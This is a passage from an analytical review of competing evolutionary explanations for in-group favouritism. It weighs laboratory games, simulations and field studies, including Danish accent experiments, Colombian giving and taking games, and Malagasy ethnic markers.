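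When the convention is hidden, someone who expects matches at the rates in the merged groups should give up as much as 0.64 points for a partner with the same badge. The experimenter must not reveal such a correlation, because if participants knew that badges predicted conventions, anyone who wanted more points would choose by badge, and the result would not test for an evolved preference.

Announcing the convention makes it possible to test whether participants choose partners by badge or by convention. A participant who follows A might have to choose between a partner with the same badge who follows B and a partner with the other badge who follows A. The first is worth 1 point and the second 2. None of the three accounts gives a reason to choose the first, so participants who do so prefer insiders regardless of the situation. Gil-White's explanation of prejudice against people who share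 one's customs implies such a preference.

The last two conditions cannot distinguish parochial cooperation from bounded generalised reciprocity. To separate them, the experimenter can repeat the giving game without telling recipients the giver's badge. Favouritism should then remain if parochial cooperation explains it and vanish if bounded generalised reciprocity does. Participants may also give more to people who share their announced convention, regardless of badge. On the parochial-cooperation account, this would mean that the convention had itself become a marker of who deserves help.

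### Favouritism from biased learning

People might also learn to favour insiders without any evolved tendency to do so. Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, start from the finding that people find it harder to tell outsiders apart than insiders. They split 1,000 simulated individuals into two arbitrary groups, and each individual repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with ten random neighbours. Helping took 1 point from the helper and gave the recipient 3.

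Each individual estimates the probability that a partner will help if the individual helps (*p*) and if the individual refuses (*q*). The individual helps when 3*p* − 1 > 3*q*, which means *p* must exceed *q* by more than one third. Both estimates start at one half, so nearly everyone refuses at first. After five mutual refusals, *q* has fallen to one seventh while *p* is still one half, so helping becomes worth trying. When individuals kept a separate estimate of *p* and *q* for every partner, about 84% of their choices were eventually cooperative, regardless of the partner's group.

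Montrey and Shultz then made individuals keep a single pair of estimates for the whole out-group. An individual with five outsiders as neighbours can experience five mutual refusals in about one round, so cooperation with outsiders initially rises faster than cooperation with insiders. But if an individual helps an outsider for the first time and is refused, its estimate of *p* for the whole out-group falls to one third, which is too low, so it stops helping all five. The other four then retaliate against the individual's entire group. Cooperation with outsiders collapses, while a refusal by an insider damages only one relationship.

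This result involves neither selection nor group conventions. Favouritism weakened when the benefit of help rose relative to its cost. It also weakened when there were more groups, because fewer neighbours then belonged to the same out-group. The parochial-cooperation account also predicts more favouritism as the cost of helping rises, at least up to a point.

Judging outsiders as a group does not always have this effect. *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* models people who stereotype to save mental effort. In the model, cultural evolution usually produces positive stereotypes that maintain cooperation, but these can quickly become negative if the benefit of cooperation falls relative to its cost.

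Montrey and Shultz's model, which they present as an explanation of favouritism between arbitrary groups, fits Tajfel's experiments poorly because the boys favoured their group without any dealings with outsiders as members of the new groups. They could only have brought the habit from experience with other groups. Where favouritism comes from this kind of learning, it should grow with experience and weaken once people can tell individual outsiders apart.

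### Where the predictions coincide

All three accounts predict favouritism in a stag hunt. In the version described earlier, a player should hunt the stag only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Players should therefore hunt the stag more often with insiders if insiders are more likely to hunt it, either because they share a custom of doing so or because members of a group expect cooperation from one another.

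A preference for insiders' welfare has the same effect. Suppose a player values each point an insider receives at a fraction *w* of one of their own. Hunting the stag is then better when

*p* > 2 / [3(1 + *w*)]

With *w* = 1/2, the required probability falls from 0.67 to 0.44. A player who thinks every partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will hunt stag with insiders and hare with outsiders. Experimenters cannot tell from choices alone whether this comes from beliefs or preferences, so they also need to ask players what they expected. Imagawa and colleagues did so and found that favouritism was associated with higher expectations of insiders.

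Punishment makes the accounts harder to distinguish outside the laboratory. Suppose a group takes 2 points from members who refuse to give to fellow members but does nothing to those who refuse outsiders. In the gift game, members then do best to help insiders and refuse outsiders, as Hammond and Axelrod's ethnocentric agents do. McElreath and colleagues would still explain this behaviour by coordination, because they hold that punishment turns the gift game into a coordination game.

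The two accounts still differ on whether the direction of the bias depends on local rules. This version of the coordination account predicts that it does. If a group punished members who refused to help guests, the same process could sustain generosity to outsiders, although competition between groups may favour rules that help the group survive. Parochial cooperation predicts a bias towards insiders whatever the local rule.

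A researcher could also remove the threat of punishment by letting people give in secret. If they still favoured insiders, that would count against the punishment explanation, but not decisively, because people can internalise a norm of cooperation, as Everett and colleagues note. They may then follow it without fearing consequences, so what began as a belief about punishment has become a preference.

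### From present behaviour to evolutionary origin

The same problem applies to evolution, because a disposition that evolved in one game may operate in another. Present behaviour is therefore only indirect evidence of how the disposition evolved. Everett and colleagues suggest that a preference for helping could have evolved because cooperation usually benefited the cooperator in the long run. An animal that deliberated over whether to flee each time it met a predator would soon be killed, and people may likewise do better if they are inclined to help than if they calculate the benefits each time. If so, generosity in a dictator game could be a product of reciprocity, even though the recipient cannot return anything.

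The coordination account can also explain generosity. If people evolved to like partners who share their marker, they may also give them more money. Favouritism in costly giving would then be compatible with both accounts. Conversely, people who evolved to expect help from insiders may also expect insiders to follow the same conventions, and so prefer them in a coordination game.

Some results are more informative than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that favouritism in giving has a 90% chance of appearing if parochial cooperation is correct and still a 60% chance if coordination is correct, because liking often carries over into generosity. Someone who starts with even odds and observes favouritism in giving should raise the probability of parochial cooperation only from 50% to 60%. If they observe none, they should raise the probability of coordination from 50% to 80%.

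## Laboratory games with assigned groups

In a laboratory, researchers control both the groups and the game. They can create groups with no history and have people play a coordination game or a dilemma. In either game, the two accounts make different predictions about whether people will favour their own group. Researchers have also used stag hunts, where both accounts predict that people will favour their own group.

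### Shapes that came to predict behaviour

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested whether a meaningless marker can come to predict behaviour in a coordination game, and whether players then prefer partners who share it. They randomly split each population of ten players into two halves of five. Everyone chose between behaviours A and B. In one half, partners who both chose A earned 41 points each, and partners who both chose B earned 21. In the other half, these payoffs were reversed. Partners who chose differently earned 1 point each in either half.

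In the first half, a player whose partner chooses A with probability *p* expects 1 + 40*p* points from A and 21 − 20*p* from B, so A is better when *p* is above one third. But players did not know which half they were in. In every period, one random player from each half swapped places, and nobody learned who had moved. Each player therefore moved about once every five periods, and often arrived with a behaviour that suited the half they had just left.

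Players also chose a triangle or a circle in every period. The shape did not affect payoffs, but players could ask for a partner with the same shape from their half, or accept anyone from that half. According to early slides on the experiment by Efferson and Lalive, players first saw the behaviour, shape and payoff of one other person in their half. They could then copy someone who was doing well, as people do in McElreath and colleagues' model. The slides list 9,600 observations over 80 periods, which implies 120 players.

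In the main treatment, players kept the shapes they had chosen. In the control, the experimenters replaced each player's shape with a random one, so the shapes could not come to indicate anything.

The link between shape and behaviour was similar in the two treatments during the first five periods, then grew only in the main treatment. Requests for a partner with the same shape stayed near 50% in the control but rose in the main treatment, where 87% of players made them in the last five periods. Players in the main treatment earned an average of 27.5 points per period, compared with 20.8 in the control, because they matched more often on the behaviour that was best in their half.

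Efferson and colleagues also tested McElreath and colleagues' prediction that people keep conventions and markers together. From one period to the next, players tended either to keep both their behaviour and their shape or to change both, especially if they had just earned 41 points. After that success, they kept both in nearly all of these cases. This shows that people stick with a combination that works, but it is weaker evidence that they copy both traits from the same person.

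### Paying for a partner with the same shape

Players lost no points for making requests in this first experiment. The half of the control group who asked for a partner with the same shape may have been indifferent, or they may have liked such partners even when there was nothing to gain. To find out, Efferson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which players lost 1 point whenever they asked for such a partner and got one. This loss is small compared with the 40-point difference between the best match and a mismatch, so accepting it is worthwhile if it turns more than one mismatch in forty into the best match.

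| Treatment | Price of a same-shape partner | Best behaviour differs between halves | Shape | Requests in later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, main | Free | Yes | Chosen each period | 87% |
| First experiment, control | Free | Yes | Random each period | About 50% |
| Second experiment, baseline | 1 point | Yes | Chosen each period | 55–60% |
| Second experiment, equal payoffs | 1 point | No | Chosen each period | 15–25% |
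| Second experiment, fixed shapes | 1 point | Yes | Chosen once | 15–25% |

In the equal-payoff treatment, matching on either behaviour earned 21 points in both halves. Everyone soon chose A, so it no longer mattered whom they met, and requests for partners with the same shape steadily declined. This treatment comes close to testing the prediction that favouritism vanishes when people know that they share a convention. The result mostly supports it, although a minority kept paying for partners who earned them nothing extra. Efferson and colleagues suggest that a few players may have had a weak preference for partners with their own shape.

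In the fixed-shape treatment, players chose a shape in the first period and kept it for all 80 periods. Shapes never predicted behaviour well, because players could change their behaviour after a move but not their shape. Efferson and colleagues compare such a marker to race, which people often see as unchangeable, and conclude that a marker can acquire meaning only if people can change it freely.

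That conclusion may depend on how often people move. Players in this experiment moved about sixteen times and could change their behaviour whenever they liked. Someone who grows up in a region may learn its accent and its conventions at the same age and keep both for life. In that case, a fixed marker could predict behaviour well.

The two experiments show that coordination is enough to produce a preference for in-group partners. The shapes had no history, and players could not make sacrifices for one another. They still came to choose partners by shape when this helped them match, and most stopped when it didn't.

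The experiments cannot rule out the parochial-cooperation account, because none of the treatments involved giving something up to help another player. People could have learned to choose partners by shape in this game and still have an evolved tendency to give more to insiders in another. The players' choices are also weak evidence that people evolved a preference for insiders, even for coordination, because anyone who noticed the pattern could earn more points by using it.

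Efferson and colleagues suggest that if similar conditions were common in past societies, people might have evolved a fairly inflexible bias towards those with the same marker, which would explain why people favour even trivial groups such as Tajfel's. Their second experiment gives this idea only limited support, since few players kept the bias when it lost them a point and gained them nothing. However, players who shared a shape on a screen may have felt less like a group than the boys in Tajfel's groups did, so the experiment may underestimate the bias.

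### Hats that players ignored

Ozaita and colleagues (2022) tested whether 360 people would develop separate conventions for partners with different markers, as agents sometimes did in the team's 2020 model. They divided participants into 24 groups of 10 or 20 and gave each person a permanent blue or yellow virtual hat. In each of 75 rounds, participants met a random partner, saw the partner's hat and chose one of two actions. Matching actions earned 1 point and mismatched actions lost half a point. In half of the groups, participants met partners with their own hat colour 75% of the time.

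Nearly every group settled on a single action and ignored the hats. In a few groups, participants began to vary their actions by hat colour, but even there one action tended to take over. Meeting people with the same hat colour more often did not clearly change the outcome. Ozaita and colleagues found that a simpler simulation, in which agents use the same strategy with everyone, fitted the results better than their 2020 model.

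Participants understood the game, since 92% of their ratings put matching above mismatching. They also did not seem to trust people with their own hat colour more. Ozaita and colleagues showed them one answer from a participant with each hat colour, then asked them to estimate the number of dots in a picture. Their estimates were not significantly closer to the answer from their own colour.

The 2022 experiment left out the conditions that make markers useful in the 2003 model, so its result does not necessarily contradict Efferson and colleagues. Each group was a single population without migration, neither action was better for anyone, and participants could not choose their partners. Once everyone takes the same action, everyone earns the full point in every round, so participants gain nothing by looking at hats. Efferson and colleagues' equal-payoff treatment ended the same way, with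 all players choosing A.

The experiment counts against the stronger claim that an arbitrary label is enough to divide one population into groups with different conventions. Ozaita and colleagues think people might respond more to markers with a social meaning, such as the accents that Ejstrup, Høgh-Olesen and colleagues used in Denmark.

### Whether the partner knows about the shared group

Bounded generalised reciprocity predicts favouritism in a dilemma only if both players know that they share a group, whereas an inherited rule or a simple preference for insiders should produce it whether or not both know.

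Jin and Yamagishi (1997), in *Group heuristics in social dilemma*, had 78 people play a prisoner's dilemma. Participants favoured their own group when both players knew that they shared a group. When only the participant knew, cooperation with insiders did not differ significantly from cooperation with outsiders, according to Imagawa and colleagues.

Jin and Yamagishi argue that this result rules out three other explanations. One is Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory, which Everett and colleagues describe as a mainly preference-based theory in which people come to see a group as part of themselves and want it to compare well with others. The others are that people feel closer to insiders and that they think insiders are better people. All three reasons for helping would still apply when the partner did not know about the shared group, but the favouritism disappeared in that case.

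The same argument counts against the parochial-cooperation account, at least for groups an experimenter has just created. It is not decisive, because an experiment with 78 people could easily miss a small remaining bias, and an inherited rule might apply only to markers people have known for a long time, such as an accent.

When the partner does not know about the shared group, the participant has less reason to expect the partner to cooperate, and the partner has less reason to think badly of a participant who refuses. Horita and Yamagishi (2010) separated these two effects in *Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity*, the experiment mentioned earlier. All 89 participants moved second, already knowing that their partner had cooperated, and they favoured insiders only when the partner also knew the groups.

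This fits the explanation that Yamagishi and his colleagues prefer, that people favour insiders out of concern for their own reputation. On their theory, people have this concern by default, even in a game they play only once. In their other experiments, favouritism also disappeared in a dictator game once participants could see that it would bring them nothing in return. A participant who just wanted insiders to have more money would have given it to them whether or not the insiders knew where it came from.

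### Favouritism in different kinds of game

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of 212 studies. It measured favouritism by *d*, the difference between average cooperation with insiders and with outsiders, divided by the standard deviation. If choices follow a normal distribution, *d* determines the probability that a randomly chosen act towards an insider is more cooperative than one towards an outsider. With no favouritism, this probability would be 50%.

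| Type of game | *d* | Probability that the act towards an insider is more cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 0.32 | 59% |
| Players' outcomes do not depend on each other, as in a dictator game | 0.19 | 55% |
| Players' outcomes depend on each other, as in a social dilemma | 0.42 | 62% |

Social dilemmas include the prisoner's dilemma and similar games with more players. People favour insiders about twice as strongly in these games as in dictator games, which suggests that much of the favouritism comes from beliefs about what others will do. Balliet and colleagues also found more favouritism when both players knew the groups than when only one did, as bounded generalised reciprocity predicts. Favouritism was also stronger when players moved at the same time than when they moved in turn. This fits an explanation based on beliefs too, since players who move at the same time have to guess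 what their partner will do. People also expected more cooperation from insiders than from outsiders (*d* = 0.41).

The small favouritism in dictator games could come from a preference for insiders' welfare. If that preference is equally strong in social dilemmas, it accounts for slightly less than half of the favouritism there. This may be an overestimate, because dictators could also be protecting their reputations when recipients know which group they belong to.

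Comparisons like these are less reliable than a single experiment that changes only the game, because studies of dictator games and studies of social dilemmas may also differ in their participants, stakes or ways of creating groups.

Balliet and colleagues also conclude that people discriminate mainly because they favour insiders, not because they want to harm outsiders. Most games cannot separate these motives, but Everett and colleagues describe one by Halevy and colleagues that can. Members of two groups may contribute to either of two pools. Contributing to the first pool raises the payoff of everyone in the contributor's group by 1 unit. Contributing to the second does the same but also lowers the payoff of everyone in the other group by 1 unit. Both pools benefit the contributor's group equally, so people who choose the second must want outsiders to lose or want their own group to be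 further ahead.

Imagawa and colleagues cite Halevy and colleagues' experiments among the evidence that people seldom act aggressively towards outsiders without provocation. This evidence is compatible with both main accounts, since neither gives people a reason to harm outsiders. It also suggests that the boys in Tajfel's experiment who chose the largest gap between the groups did not treat outsiders as people usually do.

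### Expectations in a stag hunt

Players' choices alone cannot distinguish between the accounts in a stag hunt. Several earlier experiments found favouritism in this game and at least one did not, but Imagawa and colleagues point out that none measured expectations. They recruited 300 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site for their own experiment in November 2025, and analysed the results of 287 after excluding the rest under preregistered rules.

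Participants chose between paintings and then learned that they belonged to the "Klee group", supposedly because of their taste. In fact, the experimenters put everyone in that group. Participants then played the following game, with payoffs in yen:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 200, 200 | 0, 100 |
| **Choose B** | 100, 0 | 100, 100 |

Choosing A means cooperating. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, A earns 200*p* on average and B always earns 100. Cooperating therefore earns more on average only if *p* is above one half, a lower threshold than the two thirds in the stag hunt from the first section.

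Each participant played three rounds, in random order and without learning the results. One partner was from the Klee group, one was from the Kandinsky group, and one was a stranger whose group the participant did not know. The stranger did not know the participant's group either, but the other two partners did. After each choice, participants predicted what their partner would do.

| Partner | Participants who cooperated | Participants who expected cooperation |
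|---|---|---|
| In-group member | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Stranger of unknown group | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Out-group member | 65.9% | 66.9% |

Participants who expected more cooperation from the insider than from the outsider had about 70 times the odds of favouring the insider in their own choices (95% confidence interval 31 to 156). The estimate is imprecise, but even an odds ratio of 31 would be a very strong association.

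Imagawa and colleagues also measured social preferences by asking participants to choose among nine ways of dividing money between themselves and each of three people: an insider, an outsider and an anonymous person. Differences in their generosity toward these recipients did not predict whether they cooperated in the stag hunt, and the link between expectations and cooperation remained after the researchers controlled for those differences.

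This is evidence that beliefs matter more than preferences here, but the game is not a sensitive test of preferences. If a participant values each yen that an insider receives at a fraction *w* of their own, the condition given earlier for cooperating in a stag hunt becomes

*p* > 1 / [2(1 + *w*)]

With *w* = 1/2, the required probability falls from one half to one third. Caring about insiders would therefore change the choices only of participants who put the chance of cooperation between one third and one half. These people would cooperate while predicting that their partner would not. If there were many of them, more participants should have cooperated with insiders than expected insiders to cooperate. But 224 participants cooperated with insiders, while 232 expected insiders to cooperate.

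A more serious limitation is that participants made their predictions after their choices. Someone who had just cooperated might have predicted cooperation to justify the choice, or assumed that other people think the same way. The payoffs also make a strong association between predictions and choices hard to avoid, because anyone who thinks the partner is more likely than not to cooperate should predict A, and should also choose A to earn more money. Imagawa and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that expectations cause favouritism, and recommend asking about expectations before the choice. A stronger test would change expectations directly, for example by telling some participants that insiders and outsiders had cooperated equally often in earlier sessions.

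Imagawa and colleagues also argue that shared membership itself makes people expect cooperation. In a stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, whatever their groups, so participants could expect insiders to cooperate without believing that insiders would see the game differently. But the two players always had the same information about each other's group, so the experiment does not show whether participants would expect as much cooperation from an insider who did not know the participant's group.

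The coordination account predicts that people expect insiders to act as they do, but it attributes this expectation to shared customs, and the Klee group had none. Participants would have had to bring the expectation from real groups, as either a learned habit or an evolved one. This is less of a problem for bounded generalised reciprocity, according to which people expect cooperation within any group by default.

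The treatment of outsiders is harder to explain with that theory. Participants cooperated less with outsiders than with strangers of unknown group, and also expected less cooperation from them. Imagawa and colleagues had predicted that participants would treat the two alike, and they write that existing theories of favouritism cannot explain the difference. For example, theories based on dislike of outsiders do not explain why participants' refusal to cooperate depended on what they expected.

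They do not discuss the coordination account, which predicts that people will treat strangers of unknown group better than outsiders but worse than insiders. If a stranger is equally likely to belong to either group, the cooperation rate with strangers should be roughly the average of the rates with insiders and outsiders. That average is 72.0%, and participants cooperated with strangers 71.1% of the time. For expected cooperation, the average is 73.9% and the figure for strangers is also 71.1%.

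This agreement is suggestive, but the parochial-cooperation account can also predict that results for strangers fall in the middle, as can any other explanation in which people expect less of outsiders. The difference between strangers and outsiders is small, at 15 of the 287 participants. Imagawa and colleagues say it may have arisen by chance, especially because they ran the experiment online with limited control over the conditions, and they call for a more tightly controlled replication.

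## Evidence from existing groups: accents, ethnic boundaries and field games

Existing groups often have customs of their own, unlike laboratory groups based on a shape or a taste in paintings, and their members may have carried the same markers all their lives. Studying existing groups shows how people use markers that already mean something to them. But researchers cannot randomly assign people an accent or an ethnic group, so the groups may also differ in wealth, neighbours and history.

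### Danish accents in three games

Researchers in Denmark designed an experiment on accents, published in 2015, to test the two accounts against each other. They recruited 4,603 participants through news, technology and lifestyle websites. Each participant listened to recordings of four people, two local and two non-local, describing a picture.

Participants then imagined playing three games with each speaker. The dictator game measured generosity. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. In the coordination game, participants tried to choose the same restaurant as the speaker and said how confident they were of matching.

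Participants were more confident of matching local speakers. The effect was strong among people who lived in the same city as the speaker and weakened with distance, as expected if people associate an accent with local customs. But they were neither more generous to local speakers nor more trusting of them. If they had simply liked local accents better, they should have favoured local speakers in all three games.

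The coordination account predicts this pattern. The pattern counts against the idea that people help those who share their accent, which Cohen suggested as a way that accent could sustain cooperation. It is weaker evidence against bounded generalised reciprocity, because that account requires both sides to know that they share a group, and the speakers never heard the participants.

The main weakness is that the money was imaginary. On the parochial-cooperation account, people should discriminate only when helping requires a large enough sacrifice, and someone who gives away imaginary money loses nothing. In two older experiments, a loudspeaker announcement asked cinema audiences for a small but real favour, which was to fill in a questionnaire. In Wales, more people complied when the speaker belonged to their own language group. Danish adults also responded better to a local accent, but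 young Danish audiences returned more questionnaires when the speaker used standard Danish. Accent can therefore affect whether people do a favour, but a local accent does not always make them more likely to do it.

The definition of "local" was also loose. The speakers came from Herning in Jutland, Copenhagen, and Næstved on the island of Zealand, and the researchers counted a speaker as local to anyone from within 150 km. Many participants therefore heard, as the local one, an accent that was only similar to their own. This could have hidden a small bias in giving, although it did not hide the effect on coordination. Danes from different regions may also have too much in common to treat each other as outsiders when they share money.

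Participants' confidence in local speakers was mistaken. One restaurant, Odysseus, was a focal point, an option that stands out so much that people expect others to choose it. Overall, 68% of participants chose it, compared with 65% of those who lived in the speaker's city. At those rates, two people would meet there 46% and 42% of the time respectively. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but there was clearly no local advantage. Participants would have done best to choose Odysseus whatever the speaker's accent.

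The Danish researchers conclude that the bias comes from intuition rather than reason. That intuition could have evolved. But people who have learned that locals usually share their habits could also carry that expectation into a game where shared habits make no difference.

### Different boundaries for different behaviours

The Danish participants used accent to judge whether they could coordinate with someone but not to decide how much to give. In another study from 2015, two anthropologists who worked near the boundary between Quechua and Aymara speakers in the Peruvian Altiplano propose a general reason for such differences. They argue that stereotyping, favouritism, hostility and the belief that a group has a hidden nature are separate adaptations to different selection pressures, not parts of a single adaptation for reasoning about groups.

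Researchers have tended to treat these behaviours as a single phenomenon, partly because they often occur together. But if they evolved separately, different boundaries within one society could trigger different behaviours. The Peruvian evidence fits this view. People had strong stereotypes about socioeconomic categories, although members of a category did not cooperate as a group. They had fewer stereotypes about communities, which were the main units of cooperation. The language boundary did not strongly trigger any of the behaviours.

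The weak response to language fits the coordination account better than the idea that people automatically favour those who speak as they do. On the coordination account, a marker matters only if it predicts conventions. According to *Ethnic Markers without Ethnic Conflict* (Tucker, Ringen and colleagues, 2021), speakers of Quechua and Aymara live in the same villages, and the language divide does not follow economic, political or religious differences.

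If the anthropologists are right, coordination and parochial cooperation are only partly rival explanations. People could use one boundary to predict how strangers will behave, which coordination might explain, and another to decide whom to help, which parochial cooperation might explain. The Danish result would not refute parochial cooperation in general, because Danes might use a boundary other than accent to decide whom to help. Hruschka and Henrich's finding that hostility varies independently of attachment to one's own group also fits this view.

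However, different boundaries could trigger different behaviours even if the behaviours are not separate adaptations. People with a single, general ability to learn which distinctions matter could learn to rely on their community for help and to guess a stranger's habits from signs of wealth. The two accounts also still compete to explain each behaviour. Villagers may cooperate within communities because they care more about their neighbours, expect help in return or fear punishment, and we cannot tell which from their cooperation alone.

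Even when people use language as a marker, they may not treat it as a sign of descent. *Language as a marker of ethnic identity among the Yucatec Maya* reports that people in Mexico strongly associated the ability to speak Yucatec Mayan with being Maya. But they regarded a child born to Maya parents as no more Maya than one adopted by Maya parents, and they considered neither child fully Maya without the language. Gil-White's Mongol respondents, by contrast, often thought that an adopted child would keep something of its birth parents' nature. The Maya result is a problem for Van den Berghe's theory that people use speech to identify relatives. It fits better with the idea that people use language to judge who has learned the group's ways, although the study concerned identity and not whom people help.

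### Why people contribute within their own group

In ethnically diverse places, people often contribute less to public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) investigated the reasons in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, using games with a random sample of 300 people from a slum in Kampala, Uganda. They divided the possible reasons into preferences, technology and strategy selection.

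Preferences are what people want, including how much they care about members of their own group. Technology here means how easily people can work together, for example because they share a language. Strategy selection means that people choose to cooperate within their group because they expect other members to cooperate and to punish those who don't.

The results supported strategy selection. In the working-paper version, Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2006) report no evidence that people in the same ethnic group had similar tastes, were more altruistic towards one another or formed more productive teams. According to the Center for Global Development's summary of a presentation by Jeremy Weinstein, one of the researchers, homogeneous communities succeed because their norms and institutions make it easier to sanction people who do not contribute.

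The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict*, a summary of the wider project, adds that the effect was strongest among people who were otherwise least likely to cooperate. This makes sense if the threat of sanctions explains cooperation, since people who want to help anyway do not need the threat. The summary suggests that apparent ethnic favouritism reflects norms of reciprocity that are stronger within groups.

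The lack of extra altruism counts against the form of parochial cooperation in which people care more about insiders. Bounded generalised reciprocity fits this result better, as does McElreath and colleagues' view that people help their group because it punishes those who refuse. The study does not show whether the norms arose, as McElreath and colleagues propose, because markers had first come to identify people with the same conventions.

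The result on teams is less favourable to the coordination account. The account predicts that people will work better with members of their own ethnic group, but only if the groups follow different conventions that matter for the task. People who live in the same slum may already know how to work with neighbours from other groups.

### Giving and taking in two Colombian communities

*Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (Ross and Pisor, 2025) measured helping separately from exploiting and harming. The study took place in two communities in rural Colombia, one on the coast and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside the Emberá, an indigenous people. In total, 230 adults played three games with real money, with an average of about 35 US dollars at stake per person.

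Each participant saw photographs of the adults in their community. In the giving game, they could keep a sum of money or place coins on any of the photographs. In the taking game, each photograph had a 500-peso coin on it, which they could take or leave. In the last game, they could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce another person's earnings by 4,000. Ross and Pisor also asked participants who their friends were and with whom they had shared food or money in the previous 30 days.

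The table shows whom people favoured:

| Behaviour | Coastal Afrocolombians | Inland Afrocolombians | Emberá in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Own group | Own group | Own group |
| Giving coins | Own group | Own group | Own group |
| Sharing food or money in daily life | No clear preference | Own group | Own group |
| Leaving coins in the taking game | No clear preference | Own group | Own group |
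| Paying to reduce earnings | No ethnic pattern | No ethnic pattern | No ethnic pattern |

Favouritism in giving therefore did not reliably go together with exploiting outsiders, and neither group singled out the other for harm. People seldom paid to reduce anyone's earnings. On average, they used 16% of the available money for this on the coast and 9% inland, and more than half spent little or nothing.

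Ross and Pisor attribute the difference between the communities to who seemed to need the money. People in both places thought one should take coins from those who could afford to lose them and leave coins for those who could not. On the coast, the Emberá lived beside a landfill after a series of displacements, and both groups agreed that the Emberá were poorer. Coastal Afrocolombians left more coins for the Emberá than for each other, but this difference disappeared once Ross and Pisor accounted for wealth, food security and other characteristics.

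The Emberá in the inland study were also poor. In both communities, the average Afrocolombian household was about 3.7 times as wealthy as the average Emberá household. But many inland Afrocolombians thought the Emberá were well off, because they generalised from a more prosperous Emberá reserve nearby. Some inland Emberá said they took coins from people who had refused them help in the past. Each side could therefore use the same rule about need to justify favouring its own members.

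This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The evidence about how inland Afrocolombians saw the Emberá comes from informal conversations, and Ross and Pisor plan to measure those perceptions in later work. Need also cannot explain why coastal Afrocolombians gave more coins to their own group even though they agreed that the Emberá were poorer.

That result is evidence against explaining ethnocentrism by coordination alone. Giving away real money had a cost, and the Colombian participants favoured their own group even after Ross and Pisor accounted for kinship, marriage and wealth. The Danish participants, who gave imaginary money to strangers, did not favour theirs. However, the Colombian participants knew many of the people in the photographs. Most friendships were within an ethnic group, so some of the favouritism may have been generosity to friends, or an investment in people who could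 help later.

### Donations during riots in Belfast

If parochial altruism is an immediate response to danger, it should be easier to see during conflict between groups. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, measured donations in two Belfast neighbourhoods in May 2012. That December, the city council restricted the flying of the Union flag at City Hall. Riots followed, so Silva and Mace repeated the measurement in January 2013 and again in May and June.

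Residents who completed a questionnaire received five £1 coins and could put any number of them in a collection box. The box was for a local Catholic primary school, a local Protestant primary school or the charity Save the Children. Residents did not know the donation was part of an experiment, so they had less reason than players in an economic game to behave as they thought a researcher wanted.

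During the riots, people gave an average of £1.03 less than before. Donations to schools of their own religion fell by £1.23, although this estimate was also consistent with no change. Donations to schools on both sides rose again after the riots, but only the increase for schools of people's own religion was statistically significant. People who felt more threatened by the other side gave less to its schools but no more to their own.

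The riots therefore did not produce parochial altruism, since felt threat was associated only with less help for outsiders. This is not strong evidence against Choi and Bowles's model, in which war acts over many generations by changing who leaves descendants. The model does not require people to become more generous during each conflict, and Silva and Mace point out that greater solidarity may bring no advantage in a dispute over a flag. The study was also small, with 228 donations spread across three periods and three recipients, or about 25 per combination on average.

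### Markers among people who depend on one another

Most models explain markers as a way to find partners from one's own group. Tucker and colleagues asked why people still mark their ethnicity when they regularly trade, intermarry and hold rituals with other groups. They studied the Masikoro, Mikea and Vezo of south-western Madagascar, whom people associate with farming, foraging and fishing respectively, but many of them do work associated with another group.

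The researchers asked 355 villagers to sort photographs of strangers. In three experiments, the villagers tried to identify each stranger's ethnic group:

| Photographs | Correct identifications | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday clothes | 65% | 33% |
| Posing as a member of their group | 80% | 33% |
| At a market | 59% | 50% |

The estimates are imprecise, but people could clearly recognise ethnicity from everyday clothes, hair and posture. They might have done better if they had also heard the strangers speak. Ethnicity was harder to recognise at markets, even though ethnic markers could help buyers there find sellers of fish or maize.

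In a fourth experiment, villagers chose workmates for an imaginary building job. An employer would hire teams of six, paying the most cooperative team double and the least cooperative team half. Each villager looked at 18 photographs and picked the five people they most wanted on their team, then the five they least wanted. They were as likely to reject a member of their own group as to choose one. Only four of about 90 people gave ethnicity as a reason for trusting someone, and three of those four preferred a member of another group.

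All three accounts could predict favouritism here, since members of a good team have to coordinate, help one another and avoid free riders, so the result does not support one account over the others. It suggests that people can recognise a marker without using it to choose partners. The experiment may have missed a weak preference, because villagers misidentified about a third of the people photographed in everyday clothes. Some villagers also chose people for their strength or skills, and may have wanted a varied team for an unfamiliar job.

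Tucker and colleagues then tested whether the three groups had different customs, using cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the share of variation in people's answers that lies between groups. For questions about social organisation, taboos and supernatural beliefs, only about 4% to 7% of the variation lay between the ethnic groups, roughly as much as between villages. Knowledge of how to make a living varied more with the environment people grew up in (11%) than with their ethnicity (7%).

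This is hard to reconcile with the 2003 coordination model, in which McElreath and colleagues never found lasting differences in markers without lasting differences in behaviour. The markers could be left over from a time when the groups differed more. The three identities arose in the seventeenth century, partly in response to kings who demanded tribute and raided those who resisted. Alternatively, the survey may have missed the conventions that matter, or some of the markers may simply be useful. Vezo women, for example, wear a paste that protects their faces from the sun, and Masikoro men wear a flannel wrap that keeps them warm while they guard cattle.

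The Mikea also show why people may hide a marker even when they want to trade. They told the researchers that Masikoro tried to trick them at market, and they kept their best clothes for market day to pass as Masikoro. If trade were purely a coordination problem, they would have no reason to hide their identity. But buyers and sellers also have to agree on a price, so a person may benefit from hiding a weak bargaining position.

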